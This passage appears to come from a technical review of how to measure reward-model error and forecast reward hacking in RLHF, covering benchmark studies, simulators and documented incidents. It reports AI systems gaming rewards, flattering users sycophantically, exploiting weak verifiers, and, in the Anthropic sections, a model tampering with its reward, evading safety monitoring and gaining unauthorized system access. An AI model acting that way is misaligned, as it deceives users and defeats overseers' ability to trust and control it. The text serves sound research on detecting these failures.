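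An outside measure of quality is necessary, but it has its own noise. If a tester compares every member with the same noisy judge, the judge's mistakes look like an error that all the members share. Using two judges with independent mistakes solves this, because their noise cancels when the tester multiplies the errors measured against one judge by those measured against the other. Afrin and Shihab built a guarantee on this idea and tried it on GSM8K with 80 pairs of answers. The guarantee was valid but too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful version would need about 100,000 pairs.

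Ensembles still helped in practice: on 120 test problems with 32 candidate answers each, averaging five reward models picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did, and the selected scores were less inflated. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly picked more correct answers than the plain average. The answers came from a small model that was right only 3% of the time, so these results may not carry over to stronger models. An ensemble is a reasonable way to decide which answers to label first, as long as some labels also go to high-scoring answers on which its members agree.

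### Each measurement expires with its proxy

An estimate of reachable-policy regret holds for one proxy, one optimizer and one range of optimization strengths. Retraining the proxy changes the optimizer's path and the strength at which true reward peaks, so the team has to measure regret again.

The five-answer pool shows how far the peak can move. Suppose a retrained proxy swaps the top two answers, so that the one with a true reward of 0.9 now scores highest. With the same labels, the estimates become 0.46 at n = 1, 0.57 at n = 2, 0.64 at n = 3 and 0.90 at n = 5, so the best n moves from 2 to 5. A limit based on the old measurement would miss most of the improvement, and a change in the other direction would make the old limit unsafe.

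For best-of-n, the team can at least sort the old pool again under the new proxy and label any answers that have moved to the top. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because optimizing the new proxy leads to policies that nobody has sampled. In either case, the team has to keep some labels out of training to test the new proxy fairly. The retrained proxy may rank those five answers correctly only because it was trained on their labels.

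Some methods change the proxy at every training step. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called R2M, which feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and keeps updating the part that combines them into a score. R2M improved win rates on a chatbot benchmark by 5 to 8 percentage points, but it uses no new human labels. For each prompt, it treats the answer the reward model scored highest as preferred and the one it scored lowest as rejected. If the reward model overrates C, C enters the training data as the preferred answer, and the update reinforces the mistake. A team using such a method has to treat the update rule as part of the optimizer and check the resulting policies against labels produced outside the training loop.

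## Which measurements predict the result of optimization

A team can label answers from every checkpoint to learn what happened in one training run, but only after paying for the run. A measurement made before training would cost less, but it must predict how much true reward the optimized policy will gain. In small random MDPs, STARC distances had a correlation of up to 0.87 with regret, although that test covered only optimal policies. With language models, researchers have mostly tested a simpler measurement, which is how often the reward model picks the better of two answers.

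### Accuracy on fixed comparisons

Developers usually measure this accuracy on a fixed test set such as RewardBench, which has about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* tested how well this accuracy predicts the result of optimization. The researchers trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. The researchers then optimized the language model against each reward model, using best-of-n and PPO without a KL penalty. For each pair, they measured the gold reward gained by optimizing the proxy as a share of the gain from optimizing the gold model directly.

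Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this outcome for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put everything in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite.) But reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different outcomes. The 90 pairs come from only ten models, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent pairs would.

If random noise were the proxy's only fault, accuracy would determine the outcome. For the independent, normally distributed noise described earlier, the paper writes the link between accuracy and lost reward as an integral, which simplifies to

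share of the proxy's gain that is real = cos²(180° × (1 − accuracy))

On the predicted curve, half of the gain is real at 75% accuracy, and about 90% of it is real at 90% accuracy. The measured results did not follow this curve. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell for any proxy as n grew. With another, it clearly fell for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as proxies for the first, so errors other than noise must have made the difference.

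The A/B/C example shows that accuracy can be a poor measure of such errors. The proxy that scores the dangerous answer C at 5 correctly ranks 99.89% of sampled pairs of differing answers, and the one that scores C at 0.5 correctly ranks 99.90%, but best-of-n has disastrous results only with the first proxy.

In the experiment, the quality of the test answers mattered more than which model wrote them. Accuracy best predicted the outcome of best-of-n when the test compared middling answers with poor ones, and the outcome of PPO when it compared top answers with middling ones. The researchers attribute this difference to PPO moving the policy further, so that most of its answers end up near the top.

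Testing only on the starting model's own answers did not consistently improve prediction. Replacing RewardBench's original answers with them lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO, but the increase was smaller than the reported uncertainty. This is evidence against reference error as a predictor, at least when it is measured as plain accuracy.

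PPO results were also harder to predict within a single subject. For best-of-n, accuracy on maths questions had a correlation of 0.61 with the maths outcome, higher than the correlation for any other category. For PPO the figure was 0.15, and accuracy on safety questions predicted the maths outcome better. PPO training on one type of prompt may change the policy's answers to others, which can't happen in best-of-n.

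### Why the studies disagree

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured the result of optimization by human votes. The researchers used DPO to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on the preferences of a different reward model. They put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes. A reward model's accuracy on earlier human votes correlated with its policy's ranking at 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model by its weakest categories. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ranking. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy, though the differences at the bottom were within the margin of error.

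*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that scores on its newer benchmark track best-of-n results well but PPO results poorly. Low scores roughly predicted bad PPO results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

| Study | Reward models | Starting model and optimizer | Outcome | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
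| *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* | 10 (90 pairs) | Llama 3 8B, best-of-n | Gold reward | 0.75 |
| *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* | 10 (90 pairs) | Llama 3 8B, PPO | Gold reward | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, RLOO | Gold reward | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

(RLOO is a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.)

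The choice of optimizer probably explains much of the disagreement. In the DPO experiment, the starting model gave 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them once. Training then favoured the highest-scoring answer over a randomly chosen one. The reward model never scored an answer from the trained policy, so its accuracy on ordinary answers was close to the accuracy that mattered for training. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model.

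During PPO and RLOO training, the reward model scores answers from a policy that keeps changing. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy on a benchmark can mislead when the benchmark's prompts and answers differ substantially from those in training. *RewardBench 2* gives a similar explanation for its own results. Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on the training prompts and still found weak correlations, so matching the prompts alone isn't enough.

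Policy gradients also depend on the size of score differences, which accuracy doesn't measure. Shang and colleagues cite an earlier result that training is slow when a reward model gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores. Dividing every score by 100 doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks, but it makes each unpenalized policy-gradient update 100 times smaller. Some methods, such as GRPO, compensate by dividing by the spread of scores for each prompt.

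The correlation also depends on which reward models are compared. Deliberately reversing labels produces models of widely varying quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Frick and colleagues instead chose popular models with high RewardBench scores, so small differences could reverse their order. With only nine models, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics and categories, and the highest of many noisy correlations is likely to be an overestimate.

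### Using best-of-n to predict PPO

Best-of-n needs no training, so a team could measure overoptimization with it and use the result to choose a reward model for PPO. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested this idea on mathematics problems with 14 open reward models and two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They drew 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to both the true reward and the proxy reward. Their measure is

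degree of overoptimization = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true-reward curve)

It explained more than 70% of the variation in accuracy after PPO, a correlation above about 0.84. It also predicted best-of-64 accuracy, but that is weaker evidence because best-of-64 is a point on the measured curve.

This is the best evidence so far that measuring one optimizer's reachable policies helps predict another's results. However, the measure isn't the same as regret. If the true reward always rises by 0.8 for each point of proxy reward, there is no overoptimization at any n, but the measure is 0.25. Testing one reward model also requires more than 500,000 scored answers.

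Kim and colleagues therefore looked for smaller test sets that give similar information, and compared 16 designs. RewardBench's mathematics section pairs human-written solutions with wrong solutions from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF. For one of the two language models, accuracy on these pairs explained 3% of the variation in the degree of overoptimization. The human solutions were much shorter than typical machine solutions, so a reward model could distinguish them without checking the mathematics. A test with three correct and three incorrect answers from a variety of models explained 94% of the variation.

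The designs that best predicted the degree of overoptimization did not best predict PPO results. One design explained about 90% of the degree of overoptimization but 74% of the PPO results, while another explained more than 83% of the PPO results. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to how the designs are scored. A strict score gives credit only if every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, which suits best-of-n. PPO depends more on a stable signal across many answers, so a score averaged over all pairs of correct and incorrect answers predicts its results better.

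### Forecasting an edit to the reward model

Developers who find a flaw in a reward model, such as too much credit for headings and lists, usually edit the reward model and train the policy again. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for predicting the effect of the edit before retraining. The method requires about 16 answers per prompt from the current policy, each scored by the old and new reward models.

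Let f(y) measure a feature of an answer, such as its length, and let δ(y) be its new score minus its old score. Compared with training on the old scores, a small update with the new ones multiplies each answer's probability by about e^(ηδ(y)), where η is the step size, and then rescales. To a first approximation,

change in the average of f = η · Cov(f, δ)

The covariance is E[fδ] − E[f] · E[δ], where E averages over the policy's answers to the same prompt. A feature becomes more common if answers with more of it gain more from the edit.

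Suppose the policy gives four answers equally often. Two have 100 words and two have 300, and one of each length contains a list. An edit adds 1 point to the short answer with a list and 2 points to the long answer with a list. The covariance between length and the change in score is 175 − 200 × 0.75 = 25, so an update with η = 0.1 raises the average length by about 2.5 words. A developer who considered only that the edit rewards lists would expect no change in length, because lists are equally common in short and long answers.

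The researchers tested their forecasts on a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained six versions of it, then continued training each version separately with eight edited reward models and a control, for 54 runs. The edits raised or lowered the reward for headings, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. Two edits made response length grow out of control, and the researchers excluded them under a rule set in advance.

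For the other six edits, the forecast gave the same direction of change for all six policies in 20 cases, and that direction was correct in all 20 after 200 steps. The method explained 82% of the change in headings, lists and length, while a simpler method that used only the changed value of each feature explained 50%. Most of the difference came from length, where the full method explained 84% of the change and the simpler one explained 7%. For three real upgrades to better reward models, the forecasts explained 66% of the change without refitting.

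The same formula can forecast whether an edit will widen or narrow the gap between proxy and gold reward. Over steps 20 to 30, its ranking of the six edits had a correlation of 0.94 with the observed ranking. By steps 160 to 200, the observed ranking had reversed and the correlation was −0.77, so a team that chose an edit after a 30-step trial would probably have chosen badly. The three real upgrades kept their order.

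The A/B/C proxy shows why such a forecast can become wrong as optimization continues. As the KL penalty weakens, the tilted policy's true reward rises as long as the proxy and the true reward covary positively under the current policy. Their covariance starts positive, reaches zero where the true reward peaks, and then becomes negative. Samples from the starting model give only its initial value. Wang and colleagues also saw the covariance change in a later experiment. After an edit that lowered the value of formatting, the covariance at a later checkpoint had doubled under one KL penalty and changed sign under another. They recommend recalculating it during training.

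### Forecasting when hacking begins

Training can also make a rare behaviour common, and the behaviour's starting frequency may be a poor predictor of how soon this happens. The timing in Deng and colleagues' coding experiments depended on the whole training recipe, so they built a simulator, SimHack, that takes the recipe as input and predicts the step at which half of the answers will cheat.

SimHack represents each training prompt by the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it selects prompts according to the recipe, draws answers at random and updates the probabilities. It uses a few real runs to estimate the update rules, which include how a rewarded hack on one prompt makes hacks on other prompts more likely. Repeating the simulation gives a range of steps at which widespread hacking is likely to start.

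The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict eight new recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its average error for the median step was 11.3%, about half the error of an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe. Its rank correlation across recipes was 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs. A median of five noisy runs is imprecise, and SimHack does better by averaging over 100 simulated runs.

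They then used the simulator to choose orders for the training problems. In real training, the four orders they selected with its help delayed widespread hacking by 97% on average compared with four ordinary orders. Putting easy problems first, a common practice, made hacking start earlier than many alternatives did. Drawing more answers per prompt, which gives training more chances to find a rare exploit, also made hacking start earlier.

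SimHack needs an automatic detector for each loophole and real runs on prompts from the same pool. It predicts when a known exploit will take over, but it can't predict exploits that nobody has thought to detect.

### Averages that hide a growing failure

Samples from the starting policy are more informative when the harmful behaviour is already common and testers score it separately. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of several, using Robometer, a reward model that judges camera images, as the proxy. Robometer looked accurate on the starting policy's attempts, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. When the researchers trained on the simulator's own record of task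 completion instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by a statistically insignificant 1.6.

The 85% figure averages over two kinds of failure. Robometer scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, but above other failures about 91% of the time. Wrong-drawer failures made up only 17% of all failures, so they had little effect on the average. If Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the figure would still have been 76%.

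Luo and colleagues use the formula for the tilted policy to predict which behaviours will become more common. When optimization is weak, these are the behaviours whose average proxy reward is above the average for all attempts. This is the covariance rule with f equal to 1 for the behaviour in question and 0 otherwise. The average proxy reward was 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. Wrong-drawer attempts could therefore become more common along with successes, despite scoring slightly lower, while other failures became less common.

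The prediction was right in all nine studies where the researchers tried it, and in seven they made it before training. In one task, the policy had to stack one cube rather than another. Because it was choosing between the two cubes, the researchers had to compare wrong stacks with correct stacks instead of with all attempts. The rule flagged one of three arrangements. Training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and reduced it to zero in the other two.

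In a further set of drawer experiments, the gap between a failure's average score and the overall average correlated at 0.80 with how much that failure grew. The reward model's ability to separate successes from that failure correlated with this growth at only 0.10. The problem also appeared on a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials after training on Robometer, 10% after training on task completion, and 8% before either kind of training.

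This check needs only 120 to 512 labelled attempts, while one training run uses 5,040. But testers must know which failure to look for, and their sample has to contain it. For example, the check would flag answer C, whose proxy reward is far above average, only if C turned up in the sample. The designers also need a true reward that counts opening the wrong drawer as worse than doing nothing. If it counted only successes, this training would look like an improvement.

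### Errors that help and errors that stall

Shang and colleagues prove that, under policy gradients, a larger error on answers that matter isn't always worse than a smaller one. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The push on each answer is its probability times its advantage over the average, which is 0.014 for the best answer and 0.372 for the mediocre one.

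The policy therefore moves quickly towards the mediocre answer. Once it gives that answer nearly all the time, the gradients become tiny and training can stall. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the initial policy gives the best answer rarely enough.

Suppose the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1. The average falls to −0.98, and the pushes become 0.020 for the best answer and −0.006 for the mediocre one, so the policy moves directly toward the best answer. This proxy can lead to a better policy sooner than the true reward does, even though its reference error is 0.97 and its mistake is on an answer that the starting model gives almost a third of the time.

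Reward error can stall training without causing reward hacking in the usual sense. If the proxy scores a common bad answer only slightly below the best one, the policy can settle on the bad answer for a long time. Full optimization would still find the best answer, because the proxy ranks it first. Reachable-policy regret can miss this problem because it compares only policies that the run reaches, and a run that never improves has little true reward to lose. A team should therefore also record how much true reward the run gains.

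Partial credit can have the same effect. In an experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, each answer had to satisfy two constraints, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start of training, giving half credit for each could teach the model only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that satisfied both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, either reward tended to work. The model's starting probabilities of satisfying each constraint didn't explain every case, since partial credit sometimes succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

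The researchers used these results to revise the accuracy measure so that it ignores a wrong ranking when all the worse answers score below the policy's average. A wrong score below that average is usually harmless because training makes the answer less likely anyway. The revised measure usually predicted RLOO results better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

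Giving more weight to answers that the starting model was likely to produce didn't reliably help. This is further evidence against relying on reference error, but the weighting was mild because it used an average probability per token to avoid penalizing long answers. Two 100-token answers with probabilities of 10⁻⁵⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would count as 0.32 and 0.10, which hides most of the difference in how rare they are.

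### All-policy distances on language models

None of these studies compares an all-policy distance such as STARC with a reachable-policy measure on language models. They test accuracy, best-of-n curves or samples from the policy, so they provide no direct evidence about which kind of measure better predicts the result of RLHF.

An all-policy distance may not predict the result of optimization well on its own. Shang and colleagues object that earlier measures for comparing reward functions don't account for how errors affect policy gradients. An error that changes the order of policies can speed up learning. An error can also slow learning without changing the order. For example, dividing all scores by 100 can slow learning but leaves the STARC distance unchanged.

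Their set-up of 13 reward models, four language models and a gold model would suit a direct comparison because it already includes the training runs. Calculating the all-policy distance would be the hard part, since a sample has to stand in for every possible answer and the choice of sample can change the result greatly.

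## Failures where training went beyond what had been measured

Without a direct comparison of the three measures, this section uses documented failures as a rougher test. The developers and researchers involved describe what they checked, what training produced and what went wrong. Almost none of them calculated any of the three measures, so the judgements below about which one would have given warning are inferred from their accounts.

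### A sycophantic update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally did well on the company's test sets before the release, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction.

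OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how harmless changes can add up this way. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.6 higher than a flattering one, user ratings score the flattering one 0.4 higher, and user ratings have a share w of the total weight. The honest answer's lead is then

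0.6(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.6 − w

After one change that moves a quarter of the weight to user ratings, the honest answer still scores 0.35 higher than the flattering one, but three such changes together put the flattering answer 0.15 ahead.

OpenAI's A/B tests used the updated model, so they did test the policy that training had reached. But the labels came from users' immediate reactions, which favour agreeable answers, and the new reward signal had the same bias. An estimate of reachable-policy regret from those labels would probably have been close to zero, while labels from people looking for sycophancy would probably have shown a loss. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and the A/B tests relied on much the same kind of feedback.

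Testers might also have caught the problem beforehand by measuring reference error. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so some of the older model's answers were probably flattering. Testers could have checked whether the new signal scored those answers above average, but only if they had labelled flattery separately.

### A reward model that resisted attack and failed in training

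A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of just the final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three such open models on mathematics. They edited fixed solutions to see how the scores changed, then searched for token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Finally, they used two of the models as the only reward for training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

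| Process reward model | Score of flawed solutions | Score after adding 100 optimized tokens | Proxy reward after training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.24 | 0.95 | Above 0.8 | Below 4% |
| Skywork 7B | 0.29 | 0.35 | – | – |
| Qwen 7B | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.0 | 0% |

Reinforcement learning reached a perfect score against the Qwen reward model within 100 steps, even though that model had looked the safest in the token search, where the researchers couldn't raise its scores at all. The policy answered every problem with only one sentence, saying it would solve the problem step by step.

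The difference arises because a solution's score is the lowest score Qwen gives any of its steps. Inserting tokens into a flawed solution leaves the flawed step in place, so the score stays low. A policy can avoid a low score by writing no mathematics, because a response that only promises a solution contains no mistakes.

The token search didn't cover that empty answer, though all-policy regret would. Any such search covers only the answers it can construct, so it gives only a lower bound on the worst case, and a failed attack is weak evidence that a proxy is safe.

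Rephrasing a fixed solution usually changed its score by less than 0.1, which suggests that style hardly affects the score. But removing the question altogether lowered Qwen's average score by only 0.07, suggesting that its scores depended little on whether a solution answered the question.

Style also mattered more after training. On new problems, the policy trained against Skywork 1.5B scored 0.64, compared with 0.25 for the starting model. Rephrasing its answers lowered the score to 0.47, so the researchers attribute 43% of the gain to style. (They had tested the effect of rephrasing on the 7B version of Skywork, so the two results aren't directly comparable.)

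A short trial of the planned training would have revealed both failures, which makes reachable-policy regret the most useful measure here. But the setting was difficult because the small policy rarely solved AIME problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. A stronger policy might have gained some accuracy along with the style.

### When reference error is warning enough

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. An automatic verifier accepted or rejected each answer, but it checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two digits, so copying the hint earned full reward.

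Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but acceptable to the verifier, and 40% were unacceptable. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

Reference error would have been a warning sign. The proxy and the true reward are each either 0 or 1, so reference error is the share of answers that the verifier wrongly accepts. If the fine-tuned model reproduced its training mixture, that share was about 0.3, and half of all accepted answers were wrong before reinforcement learning began.

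Moya and colleagues also derive a condition for accepted errors to gain ground on correct answers. Let G be the probability of a correct answer and H the probability of an accepted error. In the simplest case, where the policy has a separate adjustable score for each of the three kinds of answer, their result reduces to

rate of change of log(H/G) = (1 − G − H)(H − G)

Whichever kind of accepted answer is more common at the start becomes even more common. The digit task began with a tie, so a small advantage could decide the outcome, and copying a hint was presumably easier to learn than applying the rules. But in realistic models, updates that favour correct answers can also favour errors, so errors can catch up even if they start out less common. This happened in a simpler simulated task. When 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, correctness rose throughout. At 30% it rose and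 then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

Finding wrong answers that were accepted during training requires labels from outside the training loop. Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete training record isn't enough to identify these errors, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. When they labelled a random quarter of the accepted answers and used those labels to correct the training, 95.2% of the model's test answers were correct.

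### Cheating in production training

In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had started writing notes to a "reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding many caveats to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared and changed the training environments (the tasks and the code that rewards them).

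Anthropic noticed the problem by examining the model's outputs during training, which is a direct check on the policies the optimizer can reach. Such checks became harder to keep up as the number of environments grew. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for reward hacking, broken tasks or other faults. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

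To see what might have happened without these checks, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments it knew were hackable. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) report in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* that the model learned to cheat on the training tasks and then misbehaved more seriously in simulations, where it attacked systems outside its task, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring.

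The checkpoint from before this training never made unauthorized attacks, so samples from it would have contained none to label. If the starting model already cheated occasionally, measuring reference error could have revealed that the environments accepted cheating, but not that cheating would lead to attacks. Tests of the trained model could also miss the problem, because the model appeared aligned in evaluations with no clear grader to satisfy.

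That last result shows that reachable-policy regret can miss bad behaviour. A policy's expected reward is an average over prompts, so a team can test the right policy and still find no loss if its test prompts don't bring out that behaviour.

Anthropic found the same gap when it investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. They had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was a simulation and had no solution within the permitted scope. When Anthropic built such a test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. However, Anthropic found no single cause in the training, and these incidents are weaker evidence about reward error than the deliberate experiment.

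### How estimates of reach go wrong

A reward can affect a model's behaviour well beyond the prompts on which developers apply it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. The reward used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as ChatGPT's other responses.

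OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as creature mentions increased under that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many such mentions in the data it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and says that answers from one model can become training data for later ones. An estimate of the reward's effects that covered only the rewarded prompts, or only one training run, would have missed most of this spread.

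Reusing a learned reward can also take training outside the measured set. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot has to run forward. They learned rewards from comparisons of the robot's movements while training a policy on those rewards. They then froze each reward and used it to train a new policy from scratch.

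Longer training between rounds of comparisons improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. The researchers suggest that a better original policy produced mostly good movements to compare, so the reward model had little information about how to get from bad movements to good ones. The original policy no longer needed that information, but a new policy did because it started from random movements.

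In a second experiment, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original policies seldom visited the other room, so the reward model's scores there were largely arbitrary and sometimes very high. Some of the new policies went where those scores were high and earned almost no true reward. With the average of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging made hardly any difference to the original policies, so testing those policies couldn't have revealed its benefit.

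Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other during training, the process often preserves the blind spots they share. Good results from the pair are therefore poor evidence about the reward on its own.

More capable optimizers can reach new behaviour too. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine flawed proxies in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. It varied the size of the policy network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. In some tasks it also varied training length, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

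Five of the nine proxies led to a fall in true reward, and in four of those cases the fall was sudden. In a traffic task like the one described earlier, with average speed as the proxy, small policies let cars merge onto the highway, and only larger ones held them on the ramp. Someone who had measured only the smaller policies would have seen no sign of this, and would have predicted further improvement by extending the trend.

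Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward did not reliably reveal the problem either. In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues checked, the two were positively correlated both early in training and at the end, even where the true reward fell. The experiments used small networks in simulated tasks, so the sizes at which behaviour changed can't be used to predict when it would change in language models. But the results do show that a safe result at one level of capability may not hold at the next.

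### The case for worst-case measures

A team that had measured the A/B/C proxy at best-of-16 could reasonably approve it, but the table shows that a small change in how someone later uses it can make it fail.

| Use of the proxy | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| Best-of-16, as measured | 0.80 |
| Best-of-10,000 | −5.95 |
| Highest proxy reward within 1 nat | −1.02 |
| Best-of-16 with a new starting model | −0.82 |

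The new starting model in the last row gives A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%. Its own true reward is −0.01, not far below the original model's, but it gives the dangerous answer 100 times as often. Best-of-16 then returns C in 15% of cases.

Developers often train for longer, switch to a stronger model or share a reward function with another team. Each change can invalidate an earlier estimate of reachable-policy regret, and nobody can foresee every such change. This is the main argument for worst-case measures such as STARC, whose guarantee still holds if the optimizer or starting model changes.

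The usual objection to the yes-or-no test of hackability is that it rejects nearly every proxy, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Four of the nine flawed proxies that Pan and colleagues tested caused no fall in true reward, but the test would almost certainly reject them along with the five harmful ones.

Graded distances can rank proxies by failures that may never occur. McKinney and colleagues saw this in a small grid task. After 400,000 training steps, the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards began to grow, but new policies trained on the learned reward did no worse. Models also don't always hack the tasks that allow it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a failed attempt to produce reward hacking by training coding models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

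That reply is convincing when a team is choosing a proxy for a particular training run. It is a much weaker reason to relax about later uses, because a harmless run is evidence only about the policies it reached. EleutherAI's result could change with a larger model or longer training, as the argument for worst-case measures predicts. A team needs to know how far it can depart from its plan before the proxy fails, and neither a worst-case distance nor a test at the planned strength measures this.

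### Testing well above the planned strength

A practical compromise is to measure the true reward at a much higher optimization strength than the team intends to use. Tiwari and colleagues similarly recommend a trial of reinforcement learning against a reward model before deploying it.

For best-of-n, stronger tests also require fewer labels. Suppose a team plans to use best-of-16 with the A/B/C proxy and tests best-of-1,600. At n = 16, the proxy picks the dangerous answer in 0.16% of batches, so the team would have to label about 1,900 selected answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At n = 1,600, the proxy picks it in 15% of batches, and 19 labels are enough. Both tests use about 30,000 samples, but generating samples usually costs far less than labelling them.

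The stronger test also ranks the three example proxies usefully. Up to n = 1,600, reachable-policy regret is 1.57 for the proxy that scores C at 5 and zero for the other two. All-policy regret hardly distinguishes the proxy that scores C at 5 from the one that scores it at 0.5.

The failing proxy still works well at the planned best-of-16, so its bad result at high optimization strength doesn't mean that the planned use is unsafe. Almost any imperfect proxy will fail under strong enough optimization, so the team should decide beforehand how far past the planned strength to test, and use the same margin for every candidate. It can then compare how much further each proxy can be optimized before it fails. The failing proxy's true reward peaks at n = 43, less than three times the planned n, which leaves little room to increase n later.

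For reinforcement learning, a stronger test could use more training steps, a weaker KL penalty or a larger policy. Pan and colleagues' results suggest varying policy size as well as training length, because some of the sudden drops appeared only in larger networks. However, a developer training its most capable model has no stronger model to test with.

A possible substitute is seeding, in which the team fine-tunes the starting model on examples of a suspected exploit and then checks whether reinforcement learning makes the exploit more common. Moya and colleagues did this to study verifier errors, and the same design could work as a safety test. The team would avoid a long wait for training to discover a rare exploit by chance, but seeding, like the SimHack simulator, covers only exploits that someone has already thought of.

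A stress test that varies only the optimization strength still misses the failures that McKinney and colleagues found. They recommend training new policies from scratch on the frozen reward, which is especially important if another team will reuse that reward. The test prompts also need to vary, and some should give the model a clear chance to cheat, since Anthropic's deliberately trained model looked aligned on prompts without one.
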